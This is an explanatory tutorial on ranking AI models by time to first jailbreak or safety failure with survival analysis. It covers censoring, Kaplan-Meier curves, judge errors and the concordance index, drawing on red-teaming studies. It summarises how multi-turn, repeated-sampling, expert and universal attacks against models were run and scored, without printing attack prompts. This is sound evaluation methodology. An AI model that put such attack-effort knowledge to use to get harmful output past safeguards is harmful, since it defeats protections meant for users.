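# Ranking AI models by time to failure when some are never broken: concordance, ties and validity

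## What time-to-failure data look like when testing stops early

In AI safety testing, time to failure is the amount of testing a model withstands before its first recorded failure. Testers measure it in attempts, conversation turns, attack strategies, dollars or hours. Before they begin, they define the event, the failure they want to time (for example, a response that gives harmful help), and choose a judge, a person or another model, to decide whether a response counts. They also set a test budget, the maximum amount of testing they will do. If the model has not failed when the budget runs out, its failure time is right-censored, meaning that the testers know only that it is longer than the testing done.

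The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of test cases that fail within the budget. Suppose a tester allows 100 attempts at one harmful request against each of three models. Model A fails on the third attempt, model B on the ninetieth, and model C never. A and B both have an attack success rate of 100% on this request, although B took thirty times as many attempts to break. C has a rate of 0% and is called unbroken, meaning that it had no recorded failure within the test budget. It might have failed on attempt 101 or withstood another ten thousand. To rank the three models across hundreds of requests, the tester needs a method that uses the timing of the failures and accounts correctly for the unbroken cases.

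Pairs like A and B occur in real tests. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tested eight models in 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. At each step the model could take a small reward or hold out for a larger one, and taking the small reward ended the run as a failure. The event was therefore a broken commitment and involved no harm. GPT-OSS-20B and Devstral-Small-2505 would look similar on final counts alone, with 1,363 and 1,183 classified failures. But the failures of GPT-OSS-20B were concentrated at the start, while those of Devstral had two peaks, with a marked weakness late in the run.

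The tools for such data come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Medical researchers needed it because some patients outlive the study, and reliability engineers because some components outlast the test. Researchers have applied it to language models mainly since 2025. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) cites work from 2021 and 2022 that predicted when a conversation would end or break down, but that work did not time the errors of a language model under pressure.

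### Hazard, survival curve and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

Two quantities describe the timing of failures. The hazard at step t, written h(t), is the chance that a case fails at that step, given that it has not failed before. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of cases that have not yet failed after step t. A case that is intact after three attempts must have got through the first, then the second, then the third, so the survival curve is a running product:

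S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

In practice the tester has to estimate the hazards. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, replaces each h(u) with the number of cases that fail at step u divided by the number at risk just before step u. A case is at risk if it is still unbroken and still under test.

In an example test, each of ten prompts gets up to ten attempts against the same model. Seven prompts lead to a failure, on attempts 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8, and the other three lead to none within ten attempts.

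| Attempt t | At risk | Failures | h(t) | 1 − h(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 6 and 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 |

The attack success rate is one minus the last value of the curve, here 70%. It leaves out the earlier values, which show when the failures happened. The median time to failure is the first attempt at which the curve reaches one half, here attempt 3. The curve stays flat at 0.3 to the end of the test, but it gives no estimate beyond attempt 10. The last three prompts might still fail with more attempts.

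When most cases survive, the Kaplan-Meier curve never falls to one half and the median does not exist. Bogdanov and colleagues report a median time to failure of 17.0 steps for a data set in which 82% of the runs never failed, so the figure cannot be a Kaplan-Meier median. They describe it as the median for the failing runs only, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that 6.2% of all runs, more than a third of the failures, ended at the first step.

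### Two shortcuts that mislead

A tester may drop the unbroken prompts and average the rest. For the ten prompts above, this gives 23/7, or about 3.3 attempts, but it leaves out the prompts on which the model held longest. The distortion grows as models get safer. If a second model fails on one of the ten prompts, at the first attempt, and withstands all ten attempts on the other nine, its average is 1.0. It therefore ranks as weaker than the first model, even though it withstood every attempt on nine prompts and the first model did so on only three.

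Another shortcut is to record the unbroken prompts as failures at the budget. The average becomes (23 + 30)/10, or 5.3 attempts. This is the restricted mean survival time, the average time survived up to a fixed limit, here ten attempts. It should not be read as the average time to failure. If the tester had gone on to 20 attempts and the same three prompts were still unbroken, it would have risen to 8.3 with no change in the model. The shortcut also distorts the curve, which drops to zero at attempt 10, and makes an unbroken prompt look the same as one that failed on the tenth attempt.

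The three unbroken prompts could not have failed before attempt 11, so the true average is at least 5.6 attempts. A more precise estimate requires an assumption about the attempts that nobody made, and is only as reliable as that assumption. For instance, if every attempt on every prompt had the same chance of producing a failure, the best estimate of that chance would be seven failures in 53 attempts, or 13%. The estimated average time to failure would then be 53/7, or about 7.6 attempts, more than twice the average obtained by dropping the unbroken prompts.

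The same arithmetic applies to published data. In the study by Li and colleagues, a model first answered correctly and then faced up to eight follow-up messages meant to sway it. The event is a wrong answer. Of 140 held-out conversations, 88 failed, at round 5.7 on average, and 52 were still correct after round eight. Using 5.7 rounds as the models' typical endurance leaves out those 52 conversations, which are 37% of the total. Counting them as failures at round eight raises the average to about 6.6. Since they could fail at round nine at the earliest, the average for all 140 is at least about 6.9.

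### When the special machinery matters

In the table above, the final value of the curve is 0.3, and three prompts out of ten are unbroken. The two figures have to agree. If a prompt can leave the test before the budget only by failing, the number at risk at the next attempt is the number at risk now minus the failures now. Each factor in the product is then the next at-risk count divided by the current one, and all the counts in between cancel:

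S(t) = (8/10) × (7/8) × (5/7) × … = prompts not yet failed / all prompts

With equal budgets, the Kaplan-Meier curve S(t) is the fraction not yet failed at time t, so it can be drawn in a spreadsheet. Greenwood's formula, the usual measure of the curve's uncertainty, then reduces to the ordinary variance of a proportion, S(t)(1 − S(t))/n, where n is the number of prompts.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, work with data of this kind. They ran 176 prompts against AI agents (models that can use software tools), allowed up to ten attack strategies per prompt, and stopped at the first success. They timed the failures because a binary success rate ignores how much effort an attack takes, and two models with similar final rates may differ a good deal in how soon they fail. They estimate their curves with the Kaplan-Meier formula, but plain counting would give identical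 curves because every prompt had the same ten strategies. The benefit therefore comes from looking at the whole curve, not from the estimator. Their confidence intervals should be read with some caution, because the 176 prompts are 44 harmful requests in four wordings each, and a formula that treats them as independent probably gives intervals that are too narrow.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator is useful when stopping times differ. Suppose a service outage removed two of the three unbroken prompts from the test early, one after attempt 2 and the other after attempt 4. The numbers at risk at the five attempts with failures are now 10, 8, 6, 3 and 2, and the curve falls to 0.80, 0.70, 0.47, 0.31 and 0.16. A plain count still gives 0.30 at the end, because it treats the two abandoned prompts as if they had survived all ten attempts. The Kaplan-Meier estimate includes them in the denominator only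 for the attempts they completed. The curve is less reliable with fewer prompts at risk. At attempt 8 only two are left, so a single failure halves the estimate.

Unequal stopping can also be deliberate. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count how many responses a model generates to a prompt before the first unsafe one in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. In a well-trained model, the chance of an unsafe response may be one in a million. With ten responses per prompt, the chance of seeing one is about one in 100,000, so nearly every prompt is censored, and a classifier trained on those results can miss the underlying risk. Davidov and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the number of responses for each prompt, choosing the limits to get as much information as possible from a fixed total budget. They then calculate a lower bound for each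 prompt on how many responses the model should generate safely with, say, 90% probability, on average over future prompts.

Their method, like simpler analyses, lets the limit depend on the prompt but requires that the tester not change it in response to the model's outputs once sampling has begun. Breaking this rule is a form of informative censoring, which means stopping a test for reasons linked to how soon the model would have failed. If a tester gives up on prompts after a run of firm refusals, the prompts that leave the test are the ones that would have lasted longest. On those that remain, the model tends to fail sooner than average, so the estimated curve falls too fast. If the tester instead stops whenever the model seems close to failing, the model looks sturdier than it is.

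A plain Kaplan-Meier curve over a mixed set of prompts ignores the prompts' content, so it requires more than Davidov and colleagues' condition. If harder-to-break prompts tend to get longer limits, the pooled curve is biased even when every limit was set in advance. Davidov and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to prompts that were less likely to receive a long enough limit. They can do this because they chose the limits themselves.

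### Reading the shape of the hazard

The simplest assumption is that the hazard h is constant. The survival curve is then (1 − h)^t, which has a fixed half-life. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), applied this idea to data on how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human needs. If the hazard is constant, the task length an agent manages 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it manages half the time. Later analyses found hazards that seemed to fall as a task went on, and Ord gave up the hypothesis in 2026 (Zhao, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

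Zhao argues that pooled data of this kind cannot settle the question, because a falling hazard may only reflect a mix of easy and hard cases. The same thing happens with prompts if half have a constant 50% chance of breaking the model at each attempt and the other half a constant 2% chance. The pooled hazard is 26% at the first attempt, but the easy prompts soon drop out, so it falls to 18% at the second and under 4% at the sixth. A tester who sees only the pooled curve might conclude that the model becomes harder to break with repeated attempts, when only the mix of remaining prompts has changed.

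Repeated runs of the same case help distinguish the two explanations. In the example, 74% of prompts survive the first attempt. If all prompts were alike, two fresh runs of the same prompt would both survive their first attempt 55% of the time (0.74 squared). With the mix of easy and hard prompts, the figure is 61%, because runs of the same prompt tend to agree. Zhao builds on this kind of agreement to test whether the hazard within a task falls, using repeated runs published by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results are evidence against a falling hazard. In the newer release, the results depend on how METR obtained the human times. Both sets of results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Safety testers therefore have reason to run each prompt more than once before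 interpreting the shape of a pooled curve.

### Prompts, pairs of models, and whole models

The same mathematics can rank quite different things, depending on what each failure time belongs to.

A ranking may order prompts or conversations by how soon they are likely to break a single model, which helps a developer decide where to put stronger checks. Davidov and colleagues' lower bounds serve this purpose. Li and colleagues also rank conversations, but they pool those of nine models and use the model's identity as one of the predictors. Their scores show which conversations are likely to go wrong early, but high accuracy on that task does not establish which of the nine models is the most robust.

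A comparison of two models across many prompts tests whether one tends to outlast the other on the same requests. Each prompt supplies two failure times, one per model, and either or both may be censored. Talokar and colleagues' data have this form for any two of their five models. Qwen3-Next failed soonest, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 held out longest. The order stayed the same as the number of strategies grew. This stability matters because a ranking that changed between three strategies and ten would depend on where the tester happened to stop.

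Finally, each model may have a single failure time, such as the hours of expert work before the first break, as with models A, B and C at the start. The tester usually wants to know whether a risk score, perhaps from a cheaper test, predicts which models fail sooner. The concordance index measures this as the share of comparable pairs of models that the score puts in the observed order. The data are limited. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but if eight models are unbroken, 28 of those pairs have no observed order, and one lucky attempt early in a test can move a model several places in the ranking.

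Confusing a ranking of prompts with a ranking of models leads to false claims of safety. A score that measures only how extreme a request is may perfectly order the prompts by time to failure within every model tested. But each prompt gets the same score whichever model receives it, so the score cannot show which model is safer.

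## Fixing the event, the clock and the budget before testing

In a ranking of prompts or models, each failure time depends on what the tester counts (the clock), what ends the count (the event) and how long the test may run (the budget). Changing any of these can change the order, so a tester who sets them after seeing the results can often choose which prompt or model ranks first.

### Choosing the clock

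The simplest clock is the number of times the same prompt has been sent. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent each of 60 harmful prompts word for word to three small open models, up to ten times, and stopped at the first failure. Most deployed models pick their words partly at random, so a prompt refused once may work on the next try. Phi-3 Mini failed on 52% of the prompts, Llama 3.2 on 10% and Qwen 3 on 7%.

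Results on this clock depend on the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) drew 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 settings. The chance that a single response counted as harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of producing one to a small chance. A prompt with a 2% chance per try has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 49 tries. At temperature zero, a model gives much the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt tests almost nothing new.

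Conversation turns are another common clock. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an attacking model hold conversations of up to ten rounds with each target. Turns are less interchangeable than fresh repeats because the target's earlier refusals stay in the conversation. In the conversations that never produced a failure, the responses tended to settle into refusal in the later rounds. The attacker's behavior may also change. In trial runs of 30 rounds, the attacking model drifted from its goal after about 15 and started thanking the target for its insights. Counting turns would include those later rounds as survival time even though the target was no longer under attack.

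Talokar and colleagues count distinct strategies, each lasting up to ten turns. Counting strategies is closer to how a determined attacker works, but two models that fail at the third strategy may have received very different numbers of messages.

Dollars put all these units on one scale, but they bring in the price of the model. Take two invented models:

| | Price per attempt | First failure | Cost to first failure |
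|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | $0.02 | attempt 200 | $4 |
| Model E | $0.50 | attempt 20 | $10 |

D lasts ten times as long as E when measured in attempts, but E lasts two and a half times as long as D when measured in dollars. If E's developer cut the price to 10 cents, E would cost $2 to break and would rank below D again, with no change in the model. The choice of clock also affects which models count as unbroken. With a budget of $5 per model, the tester can make 250 attempts on D but only ten on E at the original price, so E doesn't fail within the budget. Attempts are the better unit for comparing how the models behave, and dollars are better for estimating what an attacker would have to spend. A tester who records both can make either comparison.

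Time to failure measured in expert hours depends on how skilled the expert is. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared 1,000 attacks assembled at random with 500 assembled by one experienced tester. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's worked reliably. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. An expert attack was therefore about 12 times as likely as a random one to work against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. Gemini was harder to break either way, but random attacks worked 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, while the expert's worked only 1.7 times as often. Testers also learn as they work. Someone who has spent a week breaking one model starts on the next with better ideas, so different testers should take the models in different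 orders.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Most scales for harmful answers run from refusal to full help, and the tester has to decide where failure begins. In ADVERSA, three judges score each response from 1 to 5, and a failure requires at least two scores of 4 or more, meaning specific and mostly usable content. A general, conceptual answer gets a 3, and the conversation continues. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, also used five levels, but level 3, which covers relevant information with heavy caveats or missing steps, counted as harmful. A hedged answer could therefore end a test under this rule but not under ADVERSA's.

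Lowering the threshold can only shorten failure times, but it shortens some far more than others. Suppose model F gives a hedged half-answer on attempt 2 and nothing worse in 100 attempts, while model G refuses 30 times and then gives complete instructions. G looks much safer with a low threshold, but with a high threshold F is unbroken after 100 attempts and G fails on attempt 31.

A test that stops at the half-answer cannot show when a full answer would have come. If the tester later prefers the stricter event, those runs are censored at the half-answer, and probably not at random, because a model that has given half an answer may be close to giving a full one. It is better to score every response on the whole scale and continue until the most serious event or the end of the budget, so that one run gives a failure time for every threshold.

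Two measures of harm can also move in opposite directions. Talokar and colleagues count a failure when the agent completes every step of a harmful plan, and separately grade how well it used its tools to do so. When the prompts named the available tools, GPT-5.1's average grade for harm rose from 31 to 37 out of 100, while the share of prompts that ended in failure fell from 50% to 39%. The margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain this. But they also found that some models completed steps from their own knowledge without calling a tool, which the judge counts as completion but which earns a low grade.

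The event is meaningful only if the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. An early "failure" on prompts like these is ordinary helpfulness, and a ranking based on them would put the model that refuses most at the top.

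The tester must also choose whether the event is a single harmful answer or a failure that an attacker can reproduce. Timm and colleagues chose the latter. They count an attack as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. An attack must first succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 more, and finally on at least 54 of the full set of 72. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were unbroken under this definition after 1,500 attacks each, but this doesn't show whether either ever gave a single harmful answer. The first harmful answer is the right event if one answer could do serious damage, while a reproducible failure is suited to testing whether a working method could spread.

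### When the judge is wrong

A judge can flag a harmless response as a failure or miss a real one. FAR.AI measured both errors for its automated judge, which counts a response as a failure only if all three of its scorers agree. Its team members labelled 600 responses by hand. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chosen so that the judge had called about half of them failures. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely failed.

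The judge and the labellers disagreed on 84 responses. Reviewers labelled these again without seeing either verdict, and overturned the first human label in 18 cases. On the corrected labels, the judge had wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless responses (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 real failures (23.6%). The review mattered most for GPT-5.5. The first labellers had found five successful attacks on it, and the judge had missed all five, an apparent miss rate of 100%, but the reviewers found that none of the five had succeeded.

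A false-flag rate of 2.3% sounds small, but a time-to-failure test usually stops at the first flag, so the tester gives the judge a new chance to be wrong at every attempt. If the rate is f and the errors are independent, a model that never fails is recorded as broken within n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.023, this is 21% for 10 attempts, 50% for 30 and 90% for 100. The 95% interval for f runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, which puts the figure for 10 attempts between 10% and 36%. The formula also makes the strong assumption that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they are concentrated on a few prompts, the judge flags those early and does not flag the others, so fewer prompts are wrongly recorded as broken than the formula predicts.

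Missed failures lengthen the recorded times. If the model fails with constant hazard h and the judge misses a share m of the failures, the recorded hazard is h(1 − m) and the recorded mean time to failure is 1/(1 − m) times the true mean. For m = 0.236 the factor is 1.31, so a model that lasts 10 attempts on average appears to last 13. If m is the same for every model, the means keep their order, but unequal miss rates can reverse it. Suppose model H lasts 10 attempts on average and model J lasts 12, but the judge misses 40% of H's failures and 10% of J's. The recorded means are then 16.7 for H and 13.3 for J.

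With both errors present, the recorded hazard is h(1 − m) + f(1 − h), which is Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for a recorded success rate applied to a single attempt. False flags can therefore obscure the differences between safe models. Suppose one model truly fails on 1% of attempts and another on 0.1%, so that their true mean times to failure are 100 and 1,000 attempts. With FAR.AI's two error rates and a test that runs until the first flag, the recorded means are about 33 and 42. The order is still right, but the gap is now so small that chance can easily reverse it.

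A judge that is equally accurate on every model can still make equally failure-prone models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each actually fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. The recorded failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly misses on the first system and mostly false flags on the second. They also point to a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models.

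FAR.AI could measure miss rates for two models, and they were similar, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. It could not measure them for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 because the sample contained no real failures by either. Of the four models in the main comparison, only Gemini was in the labelled sample. Timm and colleagues conclude that judge error does not affect the relative results. That is plausible for the gap between hundreds of universal attacks and none, but the evidence would not support ranking the two models that never failed against each other.

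These error rates also may not carry over to another test. The reviewers rechecked only the disagreements, so their corrections could only lower the measured error. The judge's own verdicts also determined the mix of the 400 responses, and the miss rate partly reflects that mix. If the judge had flagged a quarter of the responses from Grok and Gemini instead of about half, with the same reliability for each verdict, its miss rate would have been roughly 47%.

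The choice of event determines which judging error matters more. False flags are very unlikely to produce a reusable failure, since a useless attack would need 54 of them in 72 requests. But a judge that misses 23.6% of successes would give an attack that worked on every request a score of only about 76%. If the misses were independent, that attack would reach 54 about two times in three, and an attack that worked on 90% of requests would reach it about one time in six.

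Other judges do much worse. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four automated judges did little better than chance, on average, at separating harmful from harmless responses to attacks. The audit covers only responses that a further judge had already flagged, so it leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. By the paper's counts, human labellers found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful, so one flag may be weak evidence of failure. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but the counts fit its remark that the lowest harm scores were the most common.) At a 22% rate, if flags were independent, five of them would include at least one real failure about 70% of the time. The audit therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses before declaring a model broken.

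For a failure time, a human check is more direct. When the judge flags a response, a person reads it, and if they reject the flag, the test resumes where it stopped. This removes most false flags and takes little work. At FAR.AI's rate, a model that never fails would produce only two or three false flags per 100 attempts. The check doesn't catch misses, which testers can estimate only by labelling a sample of unflagged responses from each model.

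Topol's judge contradicted human labels in 17.1% of 749 test cases, but that figure is of limited use here because it combines false flags, which make recorded failure times too early, with misses, which make them too late. The judge recorded failures on only 4 of 60 prompts for Qwen 3, after up to ten tries each, so it probably flagged fewer than 2% of that model's harmless responses. We don't know whether its false-flag rate was as low for Phi-3 Mini.

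### What fifteen conversations can show

ADVERSA shows how small the sample of failures can be. Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 conversations, testing each of three models on the same five harmful goals. Four ended in failure, in rounds 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the mean failure round of 1.25 describes only those four. The other eleven lasted all ten rounds. The average over all 15 is 7.67 rounds, which is the restricted mean survival time for a limit of ten.

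Assuming a constant hazard would not give a reliable overall mean, because the failures were concentrated in the first two rounds. Four failures in 115 rounds average out to one about every 29 rounds, but three of the 15 conversations failed in the first round, one of the remaining 12 failed in the second, and none failed in the 88 rounds after that. The opening request seems to have mattered more than persistence, at least with this attacker.

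The sample is too small to rank the models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of its five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 failed in one each, so first and last place differ by a single conversation. Even the overall failure rate of 27% has a 95% interval from about 11% to 52%. Owiredu-Ashley, who had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them, warns against treating any of the results as a stable property of a model.

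All three judges agreed on each of the four failures. Most of their disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2, over whether a refusal was hard or soft. With the threshold at 4, these disagreements do not affect the failure time, so judges can agree completely on the event even when their overall rate of agreement is low. A panel should therefore report agreement at the threshold as well as across the scale.

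Judges can agree and still be wrong. The panel consisted of the three models under test, so each conversation included a model scoring its own answers. If each judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses independently, a two-out-of-three rule would cut the chance of wrongly recording a break within 100 attempts from 90% to 14%. In practice, a panel helps less than this because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports types of request on which its judges were nearly unanimous and wrong. One judge that was right 54% of the time overall was right only 17% of the time when the other three had all erred.

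### Tests that stop for a reason

The term "informative censoring" causes confusion because some authors use "informative" in its everyday sense. Topol calls censoring "informative" because a model that resists every attempt has given evidence of robustness, and later states that the analysis assumes non-informative censoring. Both statements are correct, since the second uses the statistical sense, in which informative censoring is a fault. Topol's design avoids this fault by giving every unbroken prompt exactly ten tries.

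Giving up on prompts after firm refusals saves attempts but can introduce a large bias. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts on a model, with a budget of ten attempts each. On 50 of the prompts the model has a 20% chance of failing per attempt, and on the other 50 it never fails. A complete test would leave about 55% of the prompts unbroken. But if, after three attempts, the tester drops 40 of the prompts on which the model never fails, the Kaplan-Meier curve ends at 33%.

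The same habit also prevents comparisons between whole models. If a team gives up on a sturdy model after five hours and breaks a weaker one after twelve, the data do not show which would have failed first. The team has spent too little time testing the models that are most important to separate in the ranking.

The system under test may end the session, as when a chat service closes a conversation after a refusal. This cuts off the run just when the model is doing well. If the clock counts attempts at a request, the tester can open a new conversation and continue. If it counts turns within one conversation, the run has to stop there, and the tester needs a rule for handling such runs.

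Account suspensions are harder to record, because the right treatment depends on what the test measures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to suspensions, and the interrupted runs could bias the selection. If the test measures the model alone, a suspension censors the run, and the analysis has to assume that blocked runs resemble the rest. That assumption is doubtful if providers suspend the users whose attacks come closest to working. If the test measures the whole service, suspension is one of the service's defences, so the tester should either record it as a separate outcome or let the clock run while the attacker sets up a new account.

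An attacker's failures can make the target look more robust than it is. ADVERSA's attacking model refused to write an attack in three rounds, all against Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley reports this as a loss of three of ten possible turns, although the reported averages imply 41 rounds against Gemini in total. The clock advanced in those three rounds even though Gemini faced no attack. Counting only the attacks that reach the target solves this problem. ADVERSA also had a rule that ended a conversation after two attacker refusals in a row. The averages show that the rule never cut a conversation short, but if it had, censoring would have depended on whatever in the target's replies makes the attacker refuse.

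When runs have already stopped early, the tester can still show how much they affect the result by calculating the curve twice, first assuming that every abandoned prompt failed at the next attempt and then assuming that all of them lasted to the end of the budget. In the example above, this puts the share unbroken after ten attempts between 15% and 55%. Weighting can narrow the range if the tester knows how likely each prompt was to be dropped.

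### What to fix and publish in advance

Publishing a dated protocol before the first attempt solves most of these problems. For a ranking by repeated attempts, the protocol might read as follows.

- **Requests and settings:** Every model gets the same 200 requests, in fresh conversations at a stated temperature. Two experts have confirmed that answering each request would do harm.
- **Clock:** We count attempts that reach the model, and also record tokens and dollars.
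- **Budget:** Each request gets 50 attempts on each model. Nobody stops early because a model looks strong or weak.
- **Event:** A failure is a response with specific, usable steps, scored 4 or 5 on the attached scale. We continue after a 3.
- **Judge:** An automated judge scores every response. A person who does not know which model wrote it checks each flag, and testing resumes if they reject it. We also label 200 unflagged responses per model.
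- **Interruptions:** We rerun attempts lost to outages. A suspended account censors the run, and we report the number of suspensions for each model.

Every model must have the same budget, measured in the same unit as the clock. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries per request and a reported success rate of 89%, while its rival had one try and a reported rate of 31%. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

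Any departure from equal settings needs a stated reason, and where possible the direction of the resulting bias should be known. FAR.AI ran its first round of attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, because pilot tests had suggested that both were robust, and used high effort for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so the difference worked against the two models that ranked highest. If it had favoured them, nobody could have separated its effect from that of their safeguards.

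The most valuable thing to publish after the test is a record of every attempt, with the model version, date, request, score, cost and reason for stopping. The harmful text can stay private. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the released code. They also found that these faults are often impossible to correct later without very detailed logs. With the full record, another analyst can redo the ranking in dollars or apply a stricter threshold without rerunning the test.

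## Computing the concordance index across models

The concordance index, or C-index, measures how well a risk score agrees with the models' failure times. The failure times, not the C-index, rank the models, as far as the data allow. If the score comes from a quick automated test or a statistical model, a high C-index suggests that the score could replace the expensive time-to-failure test when the next model arrives.

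Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed the index in 1982. In the notation of Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *The C-index Multiverse*, T is the recorded time, meaning the failure time of a broken model or the amount of testing done on an unbroken one. A pair of models i and j is comparable if T_i < T_j and T_i is an observed failure. Then

C-index = comparable pairs in which the model that failed first has the higher risk score / all comparable pairs

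For two models to be comparable, only the earlier time has to be an observed failure. If one model fails on attempt 60 and another is unbroken after 100, the first failed sooner. But if an outage ends the test of one model at attempt 30 and another fails on attempt 60, the pair is not comparable, because the first might have failed on attempt 31 or lasted for thousands of attempts. Two unbroken models are never comparable.

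The index is 1.0 when every comparable pair is in the right order and 0 when every pair is reversed. Random scores give 0.5 on average. A very low value may only mean that the tester entered a safety score, on which higher means safer, instead of the risk score the formula expects.

### Six models and fifteen pairs

Take six invented models, labelled afresh from A to F, each with a budget of 100 attempts.

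| Model | First failure | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | attempt 4 | 0.9 |
| B | attempt 12 | 0.5 |
| C | attempt 12 | 0.7 |
| D | attempt 60 | 0.6 |
| E | none in 100 | 0.1 |
| F | none in 100 | 0.3 |

Six models form 15 pairs. B and C failed on the same attempt, so neither failed first, and E and F both outlasted the budget. The other 13 pairs are comparable.

Model A failed before the other five models and has the highest score, so all five of those pairs are in the right order. C failed before D, E and F and has a higher score than all three, which adds three pairs. D failed before E and F and has a higher score than both, which adds two. B also failed before D, E and F, but its score of 0.5 is lower than D's 0.6, so only two of its three pairs are in order. In total, 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12 of the 13 pairs are in order, so the C-index is 12/13, or 0.923.

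The scikit-survival documentation, *Evaluating Survival Models*, describes the index as a rank correlation closely related to Kendall's tau. Such a correlation subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then divides by the number of comparable pairs. Here that gives (12 − 1)/13, or 0.846, which is twice the C-index, minus one. The two numbers give the same information on different scales, so a reader should check which one a paper reports.

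Swapping the scores of E and F leaves the C-index at 0.923, because only the order of that pair changes and the data don't show which of them would fail first. The original risk score puts E below F, so a buyer choosing the safest of the six would take E, but the C-index doesn't support choosing E over F. It shows that the score separates the unbroken models from the broken ones and orders the broken ones fairly well.

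The risk score must also come from data other than the failure times. A tester who set each model's score to one divided by its recorded time would get a C-index of 1.0, but this would not show that the score can predict failure.

### A shorter test can score higher

If the tester had stopped after ten attempts per model, only A would have failed, and the only comparable pairs would be the five that include A. Since A has the highest score, all five would be in order and the C-index would be 1.0, which is higher than the value from the longer test.

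| Budget | Broken models | Comparable pairs | In the right order | C-index | Chance that a random order does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 5 | 5 | 1.000 | 17% |
| 50 | A, B, C | 11 | 10 | 0.909 | 5.0% |
| 100 | A, B, C, D | 13 | 12 | 0.923 | 2.2% |

The perfect score is the weakest evidence of the three, as the last column shows. With a budget of ten, a random order scores 1.0 whenever it puts A first, which happens one time in six. With a budget of 100, only 16 of the 720 possible orders score at least 12 out of 13.

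A small budget can also lower the C-index. If A's score had been 0.2, the C-index would be 0.2 at ten attempts and 0.615 at 100. With a small budget, the index depends almost entirely on the one or two models that broke first. A tester who calculates it as results come in, and stops when it looks good, can therefore get a high value from a score that ranks the models poorly.

More testing could also raise or lower the index. If the tester continued until one of the two unbroken models, E and F, failed, that pair would become comparable. The index would fall to 12/14, or 0.857, if E failed first, and rise to 13/14, or 0.929, if F did.

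As Sierra and colleagues explain, Harrell's formula depends on when censoring happens in a study, because censoring decides which pairs count. Some statisticians therefore define the index only up to a stated limit and count a pair only if its first failure comes before that limit. When all models have the same budget of attempts, that budget is the limit. The C-indices at ten and at 100 attempts then measure different things, so a difference between them doesn't mean that either is wrong.

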